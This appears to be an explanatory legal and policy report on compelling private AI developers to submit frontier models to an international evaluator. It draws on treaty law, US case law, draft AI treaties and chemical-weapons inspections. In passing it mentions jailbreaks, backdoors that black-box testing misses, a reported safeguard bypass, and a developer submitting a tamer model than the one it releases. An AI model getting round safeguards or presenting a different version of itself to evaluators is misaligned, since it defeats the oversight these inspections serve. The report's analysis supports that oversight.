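# Legal Authority to Compel Private AI Developers to Submit Models to an International Evaluator

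## What it means to compel a developer to submit a model

Compelled submission means using the law to force a company to let an outside body test one of its AI models. Governments already impose similar requirements on drug makers and aircraft builders in their own territory. Doing this internationally is harder because the outside body acts for several states, while the company is subject to the law of only one or two of them. A government that promises in a treaty to let an international team test its country's most advanced models may still be unable to provide access, because private companies own the models.

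The developer is usually one of a few large firms. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* attributes the vast majority of frontier AI development worldwide to Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, a generous estimate given how many Chinese companies also train advanced models. To test a model, an evaluator needs its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, running on a large cluster of specialised chips. It usually also needs engineers who know the model's different versions and how to get the best performance from it. The company has all of these, but the treaty binds the government that signed it, which generally has none.

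Compelling a developer to submit a model is mainly a legal problem when a private company holds the model's weights, because a government that runs the project itself holds the weights and can submit them. Politicians often talk as if states could settle the matter among themselves. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). At that month's UN General Assembly, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, Germany and Singapore proposed mandatory testing and Türkiye proposed a UN convention. Some of the technical literature also focuses on states. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) imagined that states would be involved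 in major future AI projects, and suggested reading their work as an answer to how Washington and Beijing would check on each other.

### The parties

A developer is the company that trains a model and holds its weights. A firm that builds products on a rented model is not a developer in this sense, since it can submit only what its supplier lets it use. The models at issue are frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. That group changes every few months, so any legal text has to define it with a threshold.

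The home state is the state whose law governs both the developer and the place where its weights are stored. Usually the company and its weights are in the same country. When a company has its seat in one country and stores its weights in a data centre in another, a home state's usual powers are split between the two governments. The first can give orders to the directors, and the second can send officers into the data centre.

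An international evaluator is a body that several states have set up, or agreed to recognise, to test models on their behalf. A treaty could give a national institute this role, but skill at testing alone does not qualify it. Submission means giving an evaluator enough access to test a model. A compulsory power is a legal power to demand that access and penalise refusal, so an agency that can only request access does not have one.

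### Forms of submission

Handing over the model itself is only the most extreme way to "submit" it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts access by what the evaluator can see: black-box access covers the model's outputs, grey-box access adds a limited view of its internal workings, and white-box access gives the most extensive view of them. For legal purposes, it helps to sort access by what the company has to give up, which produces a slightly different ranking.

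The mildest form is remote querying. The evaluator sends questions from its own offices over a private connection the company opens, and reads the answers and sometimes the model's intermediate reasoning. The company keeps the weights but supplies computing time and login credentials, and if the model is unreleased, it also reveals that the model exists. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes such black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. It is the weakest basis for a verdict. An evaluator can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so the results depend on how skilfully it chooses its questions, and black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off) and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). The questions also pass through the company's servers, which is awkward if some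 of them draw on secret knowledge about weapons.

Testing a model with its safeguards removed requires more of the developer than ordinary querying does. Commercial models refuse many dangerous requests, so a tester who wants to know what a model could do for someone who got past the refusals needs a version without them. The company has to produce that version, keep it secure and let outsiders see its most dangerous behavior. According to The Next Web, developers already do this for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing office in the US Commerce Department, which checks whether models will help with biological weapons and automated cyberattacks. Some evaluators would also want to train the model a little further themselves, to draw out abilities that ordinary prompting misses. Requiring a modified model raises a legal difficulty that remote querying does not, because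 a statute that entitles an official to use a model does not obviously oblige the company to make a different one.

In on-site testing, the evaluator's staff work on the company's premises, using its machines. This can give them a full view of the model's internal computations while the weights stay in the building, which appeals to evaluators who distrust black-box results. However, visitors may see customer data, training methods or the next model. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes two standard protections: clean rooms, which are isolated environments for analysing sensitive information, and clean teams, whose members see confidential material but take no part in competitive decisions. Lawyers call an inspection managed access when inspectors can answer their question without seeing unrelated secrets. Regroup Playbook reports that frontier developers have begun granting independent evaluators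 staff-level access.

Transferring the model's weights is the most intrusive form of submission. The evaluator runs a copy on its own computers, where it can test in private, alter the model and continue testing indefinitely. It needs a suitable cluster and security at least as good as the developer's, because a thief could steal the same weights from either. The transfer can't be undone. Scher and Thiergart discuss a partial remedy, a sealed area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and shows neither side the other's data. They expected minimal versions soon but doubted that existing chips would withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

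They also point to a problem at every level of access, which is making sure that the evaluator has the right model. A company could submit a tamer version than the one it means to release. An evaluator that can only query the model remotely largely has to take the company's word, so a right to test is much less useful without a right to check that the model under test is the real one.

### Four separate questions

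Discussions of mandatory testing tend to run together four questions that have different answers and belong to different bodies of law:

1. Has the home state promised other states that they will get access?
2. Does its law let it order the company to give access?
3. Does its law let foreign or international officials receive that access?
4. What follows if somebody refuses?

A promise here means a treaty commitment that other states can hold the home state to, so speeches and joint statements do not count. The United States and China, whose promises would matter most, do not appear to have made one. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* quotes the US president telling Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Earlier that month, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect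 from US-China AI safety talks*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would not require either country to show the other its models.

Domestic law determines whether a government can order a company to submit a model, and that power can exist with or without a treaty. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission such a power. In the United States, MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill, the American AI Security Act, that would oblige developers to give the National Security Agency access to certain models before release. Passing it would not give an international evaluator access to those models. Even a well-funded testing body can lack access if it has no power to compel developers. New York State launched its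 own testing programme in November 2026 with more than 80 scientists and the use of a $500 million computing partnership, but Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that it can study only what companies disclose publicly.

People most often forget to ask who may receive access. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way to bypass their safeguards. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* recounts that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. Anthropic had been willing to serve foreign users, but its home government could still stop it. An evaluator with foreign staff and an ordinary account would have lost access too.

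The consequences of refusal depend on who refuses and whether they are refusing an order or a voluntary request. A company that defies a valid order faces whatever penalties its home state's law provides, while one that turns down a voluntary request breaks no law. The Next Web notes that an American developer that found dangerous capabilities in its own model could legally decline to submit it and release it anyway. Governments can still put pressure on a company in other ways. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. That dispute was not about submitting models for evaluation, but other developers have probably noticed it. If the home state itself refuses, the dispute becomes an international one to which the company is not a party.

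### A hypothetical: states A, B and N

The discussion below uses one example throughout. A developer in state A has finished training a model but has not released it. State B, A's rival, worries about what the model can do. The international evaluator is based in state N, which is neutral and has no frontier developer. The evaluator's staff come from many countries, including B. The evaluator asks to test the model.

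The request has legal effect only if A is party to a treaty in force that covers this model. A treaty limited to models on the market would not cover it, because the developer has not released it. N must also give the evaluator legal standing and protect the evaluator's files from N's courts and police. Otherwise a competitor could sue in N and ask a judge for the test results.

The request then goes to A's national authority, the domestic body that deals with both the international inspectorate and the companies. The evaluator's right is against A, so the developer can ignore any request the evaluator sends it directly.

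The national authority needs its own legal power to compel the developer. That power may come from implementing legislation, a domestic statute that turns the treaty obligation into duties on companies. In some countries the treaty may be self-executing, meaning that domestic courts apply it without further legislation, but even then it may be too vague to support a penalty. Whatever its source, the power must cover the particular company, the model at its current stage, and the form of submission the evaluator wants. For example, a power to demand documents does not let the authority require access to a running model with its safeguards off. The power must also cover testing for an international body's purposes, which a statute written for domestic regulators may not do.

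If the developer challenges the order in court, arguing that it violates A's constitution or would destroy the developer's trade secrets, the order has to survive the challenge fairly quickly. A U.S. bill described by MeriTalk, for example, allows a 30-day evaluation with a possible 30-day extension. A lawsuit could easily last longer than that, and by then the developer may have replaced the model with a better one.

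Even an order that stands up in court is not enough to get the model to the evaluator. A's export controls, which require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology reach foreign persons, may apply to weights sent to N. Depending on how A has written them, they may also apply to a citizen of B using a terminal inside the developer's own building. A therefore has to issue a licence or write an exemption for the evaluator, and it will be least willing to exempt staff who are nationals of its rival.

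If the developer still refuses, A must be able to impose a penalty large enough to matter to a company of that size. If A itself refuses, B has a claim under the treaty against A, not the developer, but B can still keep the developer's products out of its own market.

If the developer agrees to the test, nobody needs an order or, strictly speaking, a treaty. But the export rules still apply, so A can block a test that both the developer and the evaluator want. A is in a stronger position than B or N at nearly every step, and a treaty can give A reasons to use its powers without giving those powers to anyone else.

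Consent is also least dependable when it matters most, because a developer with an alarming result has the strongest motive to refuse. Some developers have themselves asked for compulsion. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged US lawmakers on 30 November 2026 to require risk assessments and to embed outside evaluators in AI companies. A developer that would admit evaluators voluntarily has good reason to want a law that makes its competitors do the same. Amodei was asking for American legislation, but an evaluator in N would need more than American legislation.

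### The position in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no international evaluator appears to have compulsory power over any developer. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times) reports that on 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking member states to agree by 2027 on a multilateral framework with independent oversight. Government testers mostly work by agreement with companies. CAISI has no statutory power to demand a model, and the framework President Trump ordered in June is voluntary. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three pending bills in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, that would set up a federal evaluation regime with power to block dangerous models. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed.

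## How a treaty obligation becomes a duty on a company

A government can ratify a testing treaty before its legislature has passed any testing law. Once the treaty is in force, the state is bound to the other parties, and under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties it cannot use gaps in its own statutes to excuse a failure to comply. The developer is not a party to the treaty, so whether it must give an evaluator access to its model depends on how its home state's constitution treats treaties and on the wording of the duty.

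States can write treaties that reach individuals directly, as they have for war crimes, but they have seldom done so for inspecting businesses.

### Treaties in domestic courts

Some constitutions bring treaties into domestic law automatically. In the Netherlands, published treaty provisions bind everyone if their content allows it, and they override conflicting statutes. France ranks ratified treaties above its statutes. Even in these countries, a judge needs a definite rule to apply. A clause such as "each party shall ensure access to frontier models" does not specify the company, the form of submission, the deadline or the penalty. A state with automatic incorporation would probably still have to legislate before it could fine a developer for refusing access.

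In the United Kingdom, ministers make treaties but cannot change domestic law on their own, so a treaty does not change anyone's duties under that law until Parliament passes an act. The House of Lords applied this rule in 1989 in a case about the International Tin Council, a London-based body of governments that had propped up the price of tin. When the council ran out of money, its creditors sued the member states. The House of Lords held that English courts could not enforce rights derived from the council's founding treaty because Parliament had never enacted it. A developer in London could make the same argument against an evaluator that relied only on a ratified treaty.

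China's constitution does not settle the point. In practice Beijing mostly uses statutes and regulations to carry out treaties that affect companies.

American law distinguishes self-executing treaties from those that need an act of Congress before courts can enforce them. The leading modern case is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). In 2004 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) had found that the United States failed to tell 51 Mexican nationals of their right to consular help, and that they were entitled to have their convictions reviewed. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply. José Medellín, one of the 51, was on death row in Texas and sought that review. The U.S. Supreme Court held that neither the ICJ's judgment nor the President's memorandum bound the Texas courts.

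Much of the majority's reasoning in Medellín v. Texas relied on the wording of the UN Charter. Each member "undertakes to comply" with decisions of the International Court of Justice, which the majority read as a promise that the political branches would act later. The Charter's only remedy for non-compliance is referral to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto, and the majority took this as further evidence that the judgments were not meant to operate in domestic courts. The President could not give the judgment domestic effect himself, because turning such a treaty into domestic law is Congress's job. He could still pursue compliance by other lawful means, which for AI might include asking a developer to cooperate.

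The court also remarked in its opinion that American courts do not generally enforce foreign judgments ordering private parties to do something other than pay money. This would be a problem for an international evaluator, because a demand that a developer hand over a model is an order of that kind.

Drafters could try to bind developers directly by writing "developers shall give the evaluator access" and stating that the clause is self-executing. But the Senate has often attached declarations to treaties to prevent that effect, and the usual American view is that a treaty cannot create a crime without a statute. A self-executing access clause might support a civil order but would be a weak basis for punishing anyone.

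### American agreements and the statutes behind them

The United States makes binding international agreements in three ways. A treaty in the constitutional sense needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present. A congressional-executive agreement needs an ordinary act of Congress, which is how the United States joined the World Trade Organization. The President makes a sole executive agreement under his own constitutional powers, without a vote in Congress.

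Congressional-executive agreements, Senate treaties and sole executive agreements can all bind the country internationally, but they differ in their effect on a company. The act that approves a congressional-executive agreement can also contain the developer's duty, the penalty and the evaluator's right of entry. A Senate treaty that is not self-executing needs a separate statute to impose a duty on a developer, and the House must also pass that statute. A sole executive agreement ordinarily cannot impose a new duty on a developer. In *Medellín* the Court accepted that presidents may settle certain claims by executive agreement, but it based this on a long practice that Congress had known of and never questioned. Presidents have no comparable practice of ordering companies to open their products to foreign inspectors.

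Congress can legislate to carry out any of these agreements, provided the statute falls within its powers. A treaty can help meet that condition, as it did in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). Lower federal courts had ruled that Congress lacked the power to protect migratory birds. The United States then made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, to protect them, and Congress passed a new statute to implement it. The Supreme Court upheld that statute, reasoning that if the treaty was valid, Congress could pass the laws necessary to carry it out.

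In *Bond v. United States* (2014) the Court took a narrower approach without overruling *Holland*. Carol Anne Bond had spread irritant chemicals on the car door and mailbox of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn. Prosecutors charged Bond under the statute implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention. The majority refused to read the statute as covering an ordinary local assault unless Congress had clearly said so. Three justices would have limited Congress's power to implement treaties.

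The dispute over *Holland* probably matters less for AI testing than it first appears, because developers sell their models across state and national borders and Congress can regulate that commerce with or without a treaty. The choice between a Senate treaty and a congressional-executive agreement therefore depends mostly on which can win enough votes. After *Bond*, a court may give a narrow reading to a statute that simply copies a treaty's broad definition of a dangerous model, so Congress would do better to specify which companies, models and forms of submission it means.

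Congress can also remove the duty. When a statute conflicts with an earlier treaty, American courts apply the statute, so a future Congress could release developers from testing while the United States still owed its treaty partners access to the models.

### Decisions made after ratification

Frontier models change faster than treaties, so drafters often let a treaty body update the technical terms. Miotti and Wasil proposed a cap on training compute in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). According to Scholefield, Martin and Barten's *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), the treaty's parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt progress towards superintelligent AI, published a longer draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature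 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would let the head of a technical body change training limits immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it.

American courts might not treat such changes as law. The closest precedent is the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), which concerned the Montreal Protocol, the treaty phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The protocol banned methyl bromide, a pesticide, in developed countries from 2005, but allowed the parties to agree on exemptions for critical uses. In March 2004 they approved 8,942 metric tons for the United States, of which up to 7,659 could be newly produced and the rest had to come from existing stocks. In related decisions, they told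 countries to take their stocks into account and to keep use to a minimum.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then authorised the full amounts, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued. It pointed out that the American stockpile seemed to be at least as large as the year's allocation, and argued that the EPA had violated the parties' decisions by not deducting the stockpile. The Clean Air Act, which implemented the protocol, allowed exemptions only to the extent that they were consistent with the protocol.

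The court rejected the claim because the decisions were not "law" within the meaning of the Clean Air Act. It reasoned that if they were law, Congress would have either delegated lawmaking to an international body or allowed others to amend a treaty without the President's signature or the Senate's consent, and that both would raise serious constitutional problems. According to ELR's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), governments can enforce such side agreements through international negotiation but not through the federal courts.

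Judge Edwards, concurring in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, called the holding "precise and limited". The ruling dealt only with the parties' "decisions". The protocol has a separate procedure for "adjustments" to its phase-out schedules, which Congress had expressly included in the statute's definition of the protocol. The D.C. Circuit noted this difference but did not have to rule on whether the arrangement was constitutional. Congress was more cautious with methyl bromide, and tied the EPA to the schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998.

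A statute on model testing could copy the wording on adjustments, so that new thresholds would apply to developers as soon as the treaty parties adopted them, but a developer would have a constitutional argument against this. It would be safer to authorise a domestic agency to adopt each change by its own rule, but that takes time. After the parties' decision of March 2004, the EPA proposed its rule in August and issued it in December. At that speed, MIRI's thirty-day emergency limits would expire about four months before an American agency proposed a matching rule. Congress could provide for faster interim rules, but it would have to do so before the emergency. The Dutch constitution, by contrast, gives direct force to suitable resolutions of international institutions as well as to treaties.

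### States legislate and host inspectors

Drafters have three established ways to write an access duty. In the most common, the treaty binds only the state, and each party promises to pass a law, name a national authority and admit international inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention works this way, as do the nuclear safeguards agreements that states sign with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The company owes its duty to its own government, under a statute that the country's courts can interpret and its police can enforce.

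Under this arrangement, the evaluator in the hypothetical depends on A's statute. If that statute covers only models already on sale, the national authority cannot order the developer to submit its unreleased model, however clear the treaty is.

The weakness of this arrangement is that it depends on A. B has to trust that A will use its powers against a company that A may want to succeed. Governments accept the arrangement because that same dependence lets A keep all its power over its own companies. A can write penalties that suit its legal system, have its officials present at inspections and, if the treaty allows, object to particular inspectors.

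### Inspectors with direct powers

The Euratom treaty, which six European states signed in 1957 and which now covers all EU members, gives the European Commission its own inspectors for nuclear material. They have access at all times to the places, data and people connected with the material under safeguards. National officials may accompany the inspectors but may not delay them. If a company resists, the Commission can ask the President of the EU's Court of Justice to order the inspection, and in urgent cases it can issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards. The state concerned must then ensure that the inspectors get in.

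The Commission can also penalise the company. In rising order of severity, it can issue a warning, withdraw financial or technical help, place the business under outside administration for up to four months, or withdraw its nuclear material. In 1990 it put a fuel plant at Lingen, in Germany, under temporary administration after the plant had sent enriched uranium abroad without declaring it, and the Court of Justice upheld the decision.

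An evaluator with these powers would write to the developer in A directly. The developer would owe the duty to the evaluator, and would take any challenge to whatever court the treaty provided. A's own legislation would matter much less, because the developer would owe the duty even if A had not passed a testing law. A would still have to supply police if the developer refused entry, and let its courts enforce the fine.

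Few states could agree to this. Euratom's members had already accepted European institutions with power over private parties and a court to supervise them. A and B are rivals with no common court, and each would be giving power over its leading companies to a body that employs the other's citizens. In the United States, the concerns about delegation in the methyl bromide case would be much stronger, since this body would issue orders to companies. Euratom also excludes material meant for defence. A similar exception for AI would tempt any developer with a military contract to describe its best model as a defence project.

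### Contracts under a sponsoring state

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea sets up another arrangement for mining the ocean floor beyond national waters. No state owns that seabed, so a company that wants to explore it signs a contract with the International Seabed Authority. A state that is party to the convention must sponsor the company and ensure that it complies. The contract obliges the company to admit the Authority's inspectors to its vessels and installations. If the company breaches the contract, the Authority can impose monetary penalties and, in serious cases, suspend or end the contract.

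Nauru, which sponsored one such company, worried that it could not pay for an accident at sea. In 2010 its concerns led the Authority's council to ask the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea what sponsoring states owe. The chamber's advisory opinion of 1 February 2011 rests on a distinction between duties of conduct and duties of result. A state with a duty of result is in breach if the promised outcome does not happen. A state with a duty of conduct must make serious efforts with adequate means, and it may comply even when the company misbehaves.

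The chamber held that the responsibility "to ensure" a contractor's compliance is a duty of conduct, which it described as due diligence. The standard of diligence can change with new knowledge and is stricter for riskier activities. The opinion also lists duties that fall on the state itself, such as helping the Authority and applying a precautionary approach. A state could not meet its obligations merely by signing a contract with the company. It needed laws, regulations and administrative measures. The chamber expected the same care from rich and poor states, partly so that companies would not seek out lenient sponsors.

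This left a gap in liability. A state that has taken all the appropriate measures does not have to pay for damage its contractor causes, even if the contractor cannot pay. Under the same reading of a testing treaty, A could pass a reasonable statute, prosecute the developer and lose, and B would have no claim. If the drafters want A to answer for the outcome, they should write that A "shall provide" access, because "shall ensure" would let A argue that trying was enough.

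Under the contract arrangement, the developer in the hypothetical signs a contract with the evaluator in N, agreeing to submit each new model in a stated form and to accept arbitration. A sponsors the contract and passes the law that backs it. This looks attractive at first because the evaluator can act against the developer for breach without waiting for A, and the developer knows in advance what it has agreed to show.

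Getting a developer to sign a contract would be difficult. Companies sign with the Seabed Authority because it controls access to something they want, but developers don't need the evaluator's permission to train a model. Other states would have to create the incentive, for example by selling advanced chips only to companies with a contract. Companies can also try to bypass the Authority. The United States never joined the convention, and in April 2025 The Metals Company, whose subsidiaries hold exploration contracts sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, applied for permission to mine under American law instead. A developer might likewise move to a state that doesn't sponsor companies, although moving a frontier AI company is harder than filing an application.

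### Access clauses in draft AI treaties

Nearly all the published drafts for AI put the duty on states, although some of their language suggests otherwise. MIRI's draft has two versions, the 2025 paper and one on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The paper calls the international agency the Coalition Technical Body, and the website calls it the ISIA.

| Draft | Access it provides | Who is bound | Left to domestic law |
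|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, Article IV | The state gives the agency checkpoints (saved copies of a model) and the final model on request | The state | A power to take the weights from the developer and send them to a foreign body |
| *Article XIII* | The agency "may require evaluations" at its own or monitored facilities | Nobody by name; in context, the state | The order, the penalty and the developer's right to object |
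| *Article X* | Entry to a suspected site within 24 hours | The state where the site is | A search power that works within a day |
| *Article IX* | Agency auditors embedded in selected high-risk organisations | The state, which must assist | Any duty on the organisation to admit them |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Grey- or white-box testing by public institutes during development | The state | Nearly all of the duty on the developer |

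Article XIII is the closest that MIRI's draft comes to a general power to test models, but it does not state from whom the agency may require an evaluation. The answer is probably the state, because Article IV requires the state to provide a copy of any monitored model when the agency asks, which means transferring the model's weights. The wording that the state "will provide" the model also reads as a duty of result, so a state whose courts blocked the transfer would seem to be in breach.

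The developer appears in Article XIII only as the "model owner", whose permission other states need to access the model. In the paper's version, this protection may conflict with another article that requires the agency to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. The drafters would have to clarify whether a copy of a model counts as information.

The clause also covers fewer models than its wording suggests. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* bans training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs in training) and monitors those above 10^22. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that the draft describes as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Article XIII applies to models trained within the limits, and the agency uses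 the results to decide whether the limits should change. In the hypothetical, A's developer has just trained a frontier model, so A would normally have broken the treaty by allowing the training. The evaluator would have no reason to test the model unless the agency had granted an exemption.

One clause in the website version reads like directly applicable law. Under *Article X*, any contract term that purports to stop a whistleblower from reporting violations "shall be void and unenforceable". A court could apply that to an employment contract without further definition, and an access clause would have to be as precise to be self-executing. Like Euratom inspectors, the auditors in *Article IX* would work inside the organisations they watch, but the article only requires states to help them. It gives them no right to enter and provides no sanction.

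In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI's drafters describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law" and offer the text as an illustration. The precedents they cite for restricting private industry are statutes that the U.S. Congress passed to carry out treaties, including the one on chemical weapons. This suggests that they expect domestic legislation to carry out their treaty too.

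The requirements in the 2025 treaty proposal by Scholefield and colleagues begin when a model's training passes a computing threshold. AI safety institutes or other public bodies would then test the model at intervals during development, with at least a partial view of its internal workings. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, states "should ensure" that development paused. The paper's abstract gives the authority to pause to an international network of institutes, while its recommendations give states the ultimate responsibility for enforcement. Giving the network that authority would require something like Euratom's powers, whereas enforcement by states needs only a statute in each country. The seabed chamber read "ensure" as a duty of conduct, so a state that tried to stop a developer and failed might still have complied.

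The proposal makes an international inspectorate optional and suggests that it verify compliance. In the hypothetical, A's own institute would probably test the model, and B would receive the result. According to the proposal, institutes may get deep access only to models developed in their own jurisdictions, so each would have to recognise the others' findings. This avoids the trouble of admitting B's nationals to A's laboratory, but B has to rely on a report written by its rival.

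In a paper on domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI and a proposed alliance project, Belfield (2024) also relies on domestic regulators to bind companies, with an international agency to harmonise and monitor those regulators. He adds an incentive that the other proposals mostly lack. A state without a certified regime could not import advanced chips, and a government could stop a developer that rejected oversight from assembling enough chips for a frontier training run. If A depended on foreign chips, it would have a strong reason to pass the testing statute and enforce it. If A controlled the chip supply, the import ban would give it little reason to act, and the developer's duty would still depend on A's own legislature.

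## Chemical weapons inspections of private plants as a working example

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have visited privately owned factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. The Convention relies on each state's own statutes to give them access. Many chemicals used in weapons are also used to make plastics, pesticides and medicines, so the OPCW checks that commercial plants operate as their governments have declared. By the end of August 2025 it had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, according to its paper for a UN conference, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025).

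The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, meeting its target for the year, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (March 2026). Only 70 were at facilities for chemicals that the convention lists. The other 130 were at ordinary chemical plants that might be able to make weapons materials. The OPCW planned 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but the Director-General warned that travel costs, worsening security and restrictions in several countries might prevent it from completing the 2026 programme. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) supports a return to 241.

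### From the treaty to the factory gate

The Chemical Weapons Convention places its duties on states, not directly on private companies. If a private company in Ohio makes 500 tonnes of acetone a year, Articles VI and VII, as published by the OPCW, require the United States to open the plant to verification, grant inspectors access and adopt whatever measures it needs to do so. The United States must also make it a crime for private persons to do what the convention forbids to states, and name a national authority to deal with the OPCW.

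Some states have been slow to legislate. The United States ratified the convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing statute until October 1998, and the OPCW received no declaration from American commercial industry until 2000. Other countries have taken much longer. In 2025, the OPCW counted five states with only partial legislation and five with none among the 24 in the UN conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Three of the five with none were parties to the convention.

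The convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules, from nerve agents with almost no peaceful use to industrial chemicals that companies make in bulk. The acetone made at the Ohio plant is not in any of them, but the plant still falls under the regime because it makes more than 200 tonnes of organic chemicals a year, which suggests that it could make more dangerous ones. The threshold is 30 tonnes for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements found in many chemical weapons. Each year the company reports its output to the American authorities, who have 90 days from the end of the year to pass the information to the OPCW. Plants that handle enough of a scheduled chemical must also forecast the coming year's activity. In Britain about 350 organisations supply such information, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025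 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

The OPCW chooses sites of this kind by a lottery weighted by geography and by what it already knows about each plant. It gives the government at least 120 hours' notice. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the American national authority must send the owner a written notice within six hours of hearing from the OPCW, or as soon as possible afterward. The notice explains why the OPCW chose the plant and names the inspectors.

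American officials, who must include an FBI agent, accompany the inspectors throughout the visit. None may come from the Environmental Protection Agency or the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplace safety, so the owner has less reason to fear that a treaty inspection will turn into a search for unrelated violations. In India, the National Authority instructs its escort officers to protect the plant's confidential information and clear up any doubts that arise during the inspection.

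For sites that handle the more dangerous chemicals, the OPCW and the government usually negotiate a facility agreement, which settles in advance where inspectors may go, which records they may read and how they will take samples. The acetone plant would have one only if the American government had asked for it. Under the American statute, a facility agreement can replace the ordinary inspection procedures.

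Once inside, the inspectors tour the plant and compare its equipment and records with the declaration. American law does not let them inspect research, pricing, personnel or financial data unless the convention requires it. If they need a sample, the owner decides who takes it. A visit to a plant like this lasts no more than a day unless the government agrees to extend it. Inspectors visited three British industrial sites in 2025, and one visit included sampling.

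Managed access lets companies protect secrets unrelated to the inspection. The convention lists the methods in most detail in its rules for challenge inspections, which are requested by another state (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*). The inspected state can remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, or limit a sample test to whether listed chemicals are present. It must then make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way. For example, a plant might cover a control panel that shows its operating temperatures and let the inspectors test the pipe beside it.

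The inspectors discuss their preliminary findings with plant staff and government officials before they leave, and write a factual report within ten days. The government can add comments before the report goes to the Director-General. If the report identifies a problem, the OPCW raises it with the United States, not the company. The OPCW's 2025 inspections in Britain left no unresolved issues.

### Challenge inspections

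*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, contains the text of Article IX, which lets any party that suspects a violation request a challenge inspection of any place in another party's territory. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of all its members vote against it within 12 hours because the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The accusing and accused states cannot take part in that decision.

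| | Routine industry inspection | Challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The OPCW | Another state |
| Where | A declared plant | Anywhere under the accused state's jurisdiction or control |
| Notice to the government | 120 hours for most plants, 48 for Schedule 2 sites | At least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country |
| Time on site | Up to 24 hours for most plants, 96 for Schedule 2 sites | Up to 84 hours |
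| US warrant if the owner refuses | Administrative | Criminal, with probable cause |
| Number carried out | 4,891 by August 2025 | None by October 2025 |

The accused state gets 12 hours' notice, but it can dispute the boundaries of the site and has up to 108 hours after the team lands to let the inspectors in. Within 12 hours of the landing, it must begin recording vehicles that leave the site, to stop evidence from disappearing in the meantime. The inspectors take over the monitoring when they reach the perimeter. No national of either state may join the team, but the accusing state can send an observer if the accused state agrees.

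The inspected state may use managed access to protect its national security, but not to hide a violation. The final report, which goes to every party, must assess how much access and cooperation the inspectors received, so a government that obstructs the inspection has to explain itself to the other parties even if the inspectors find nothing.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Cuba has accused the United States of violating the convention at its Guantánamo Bay base but did not request a challenge inspection. Some officials and analysts worry that the threat of such an inspection will stop deterring violations if nobody carries one out. Negotiators of an AI testing treaty could therefore draw on extensive experience of routine inspections, but only on written rules for challenge inspections, which a state would want if it suspected another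 of hiding a model.

### Refusing entry in the United States

If the OPCW selects the Ohio plant, the government must first ask for the owner's consent. Under the U.S. Code, the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". The government may then apply for a warrant, normally in a proceeding that the owner does not attend.

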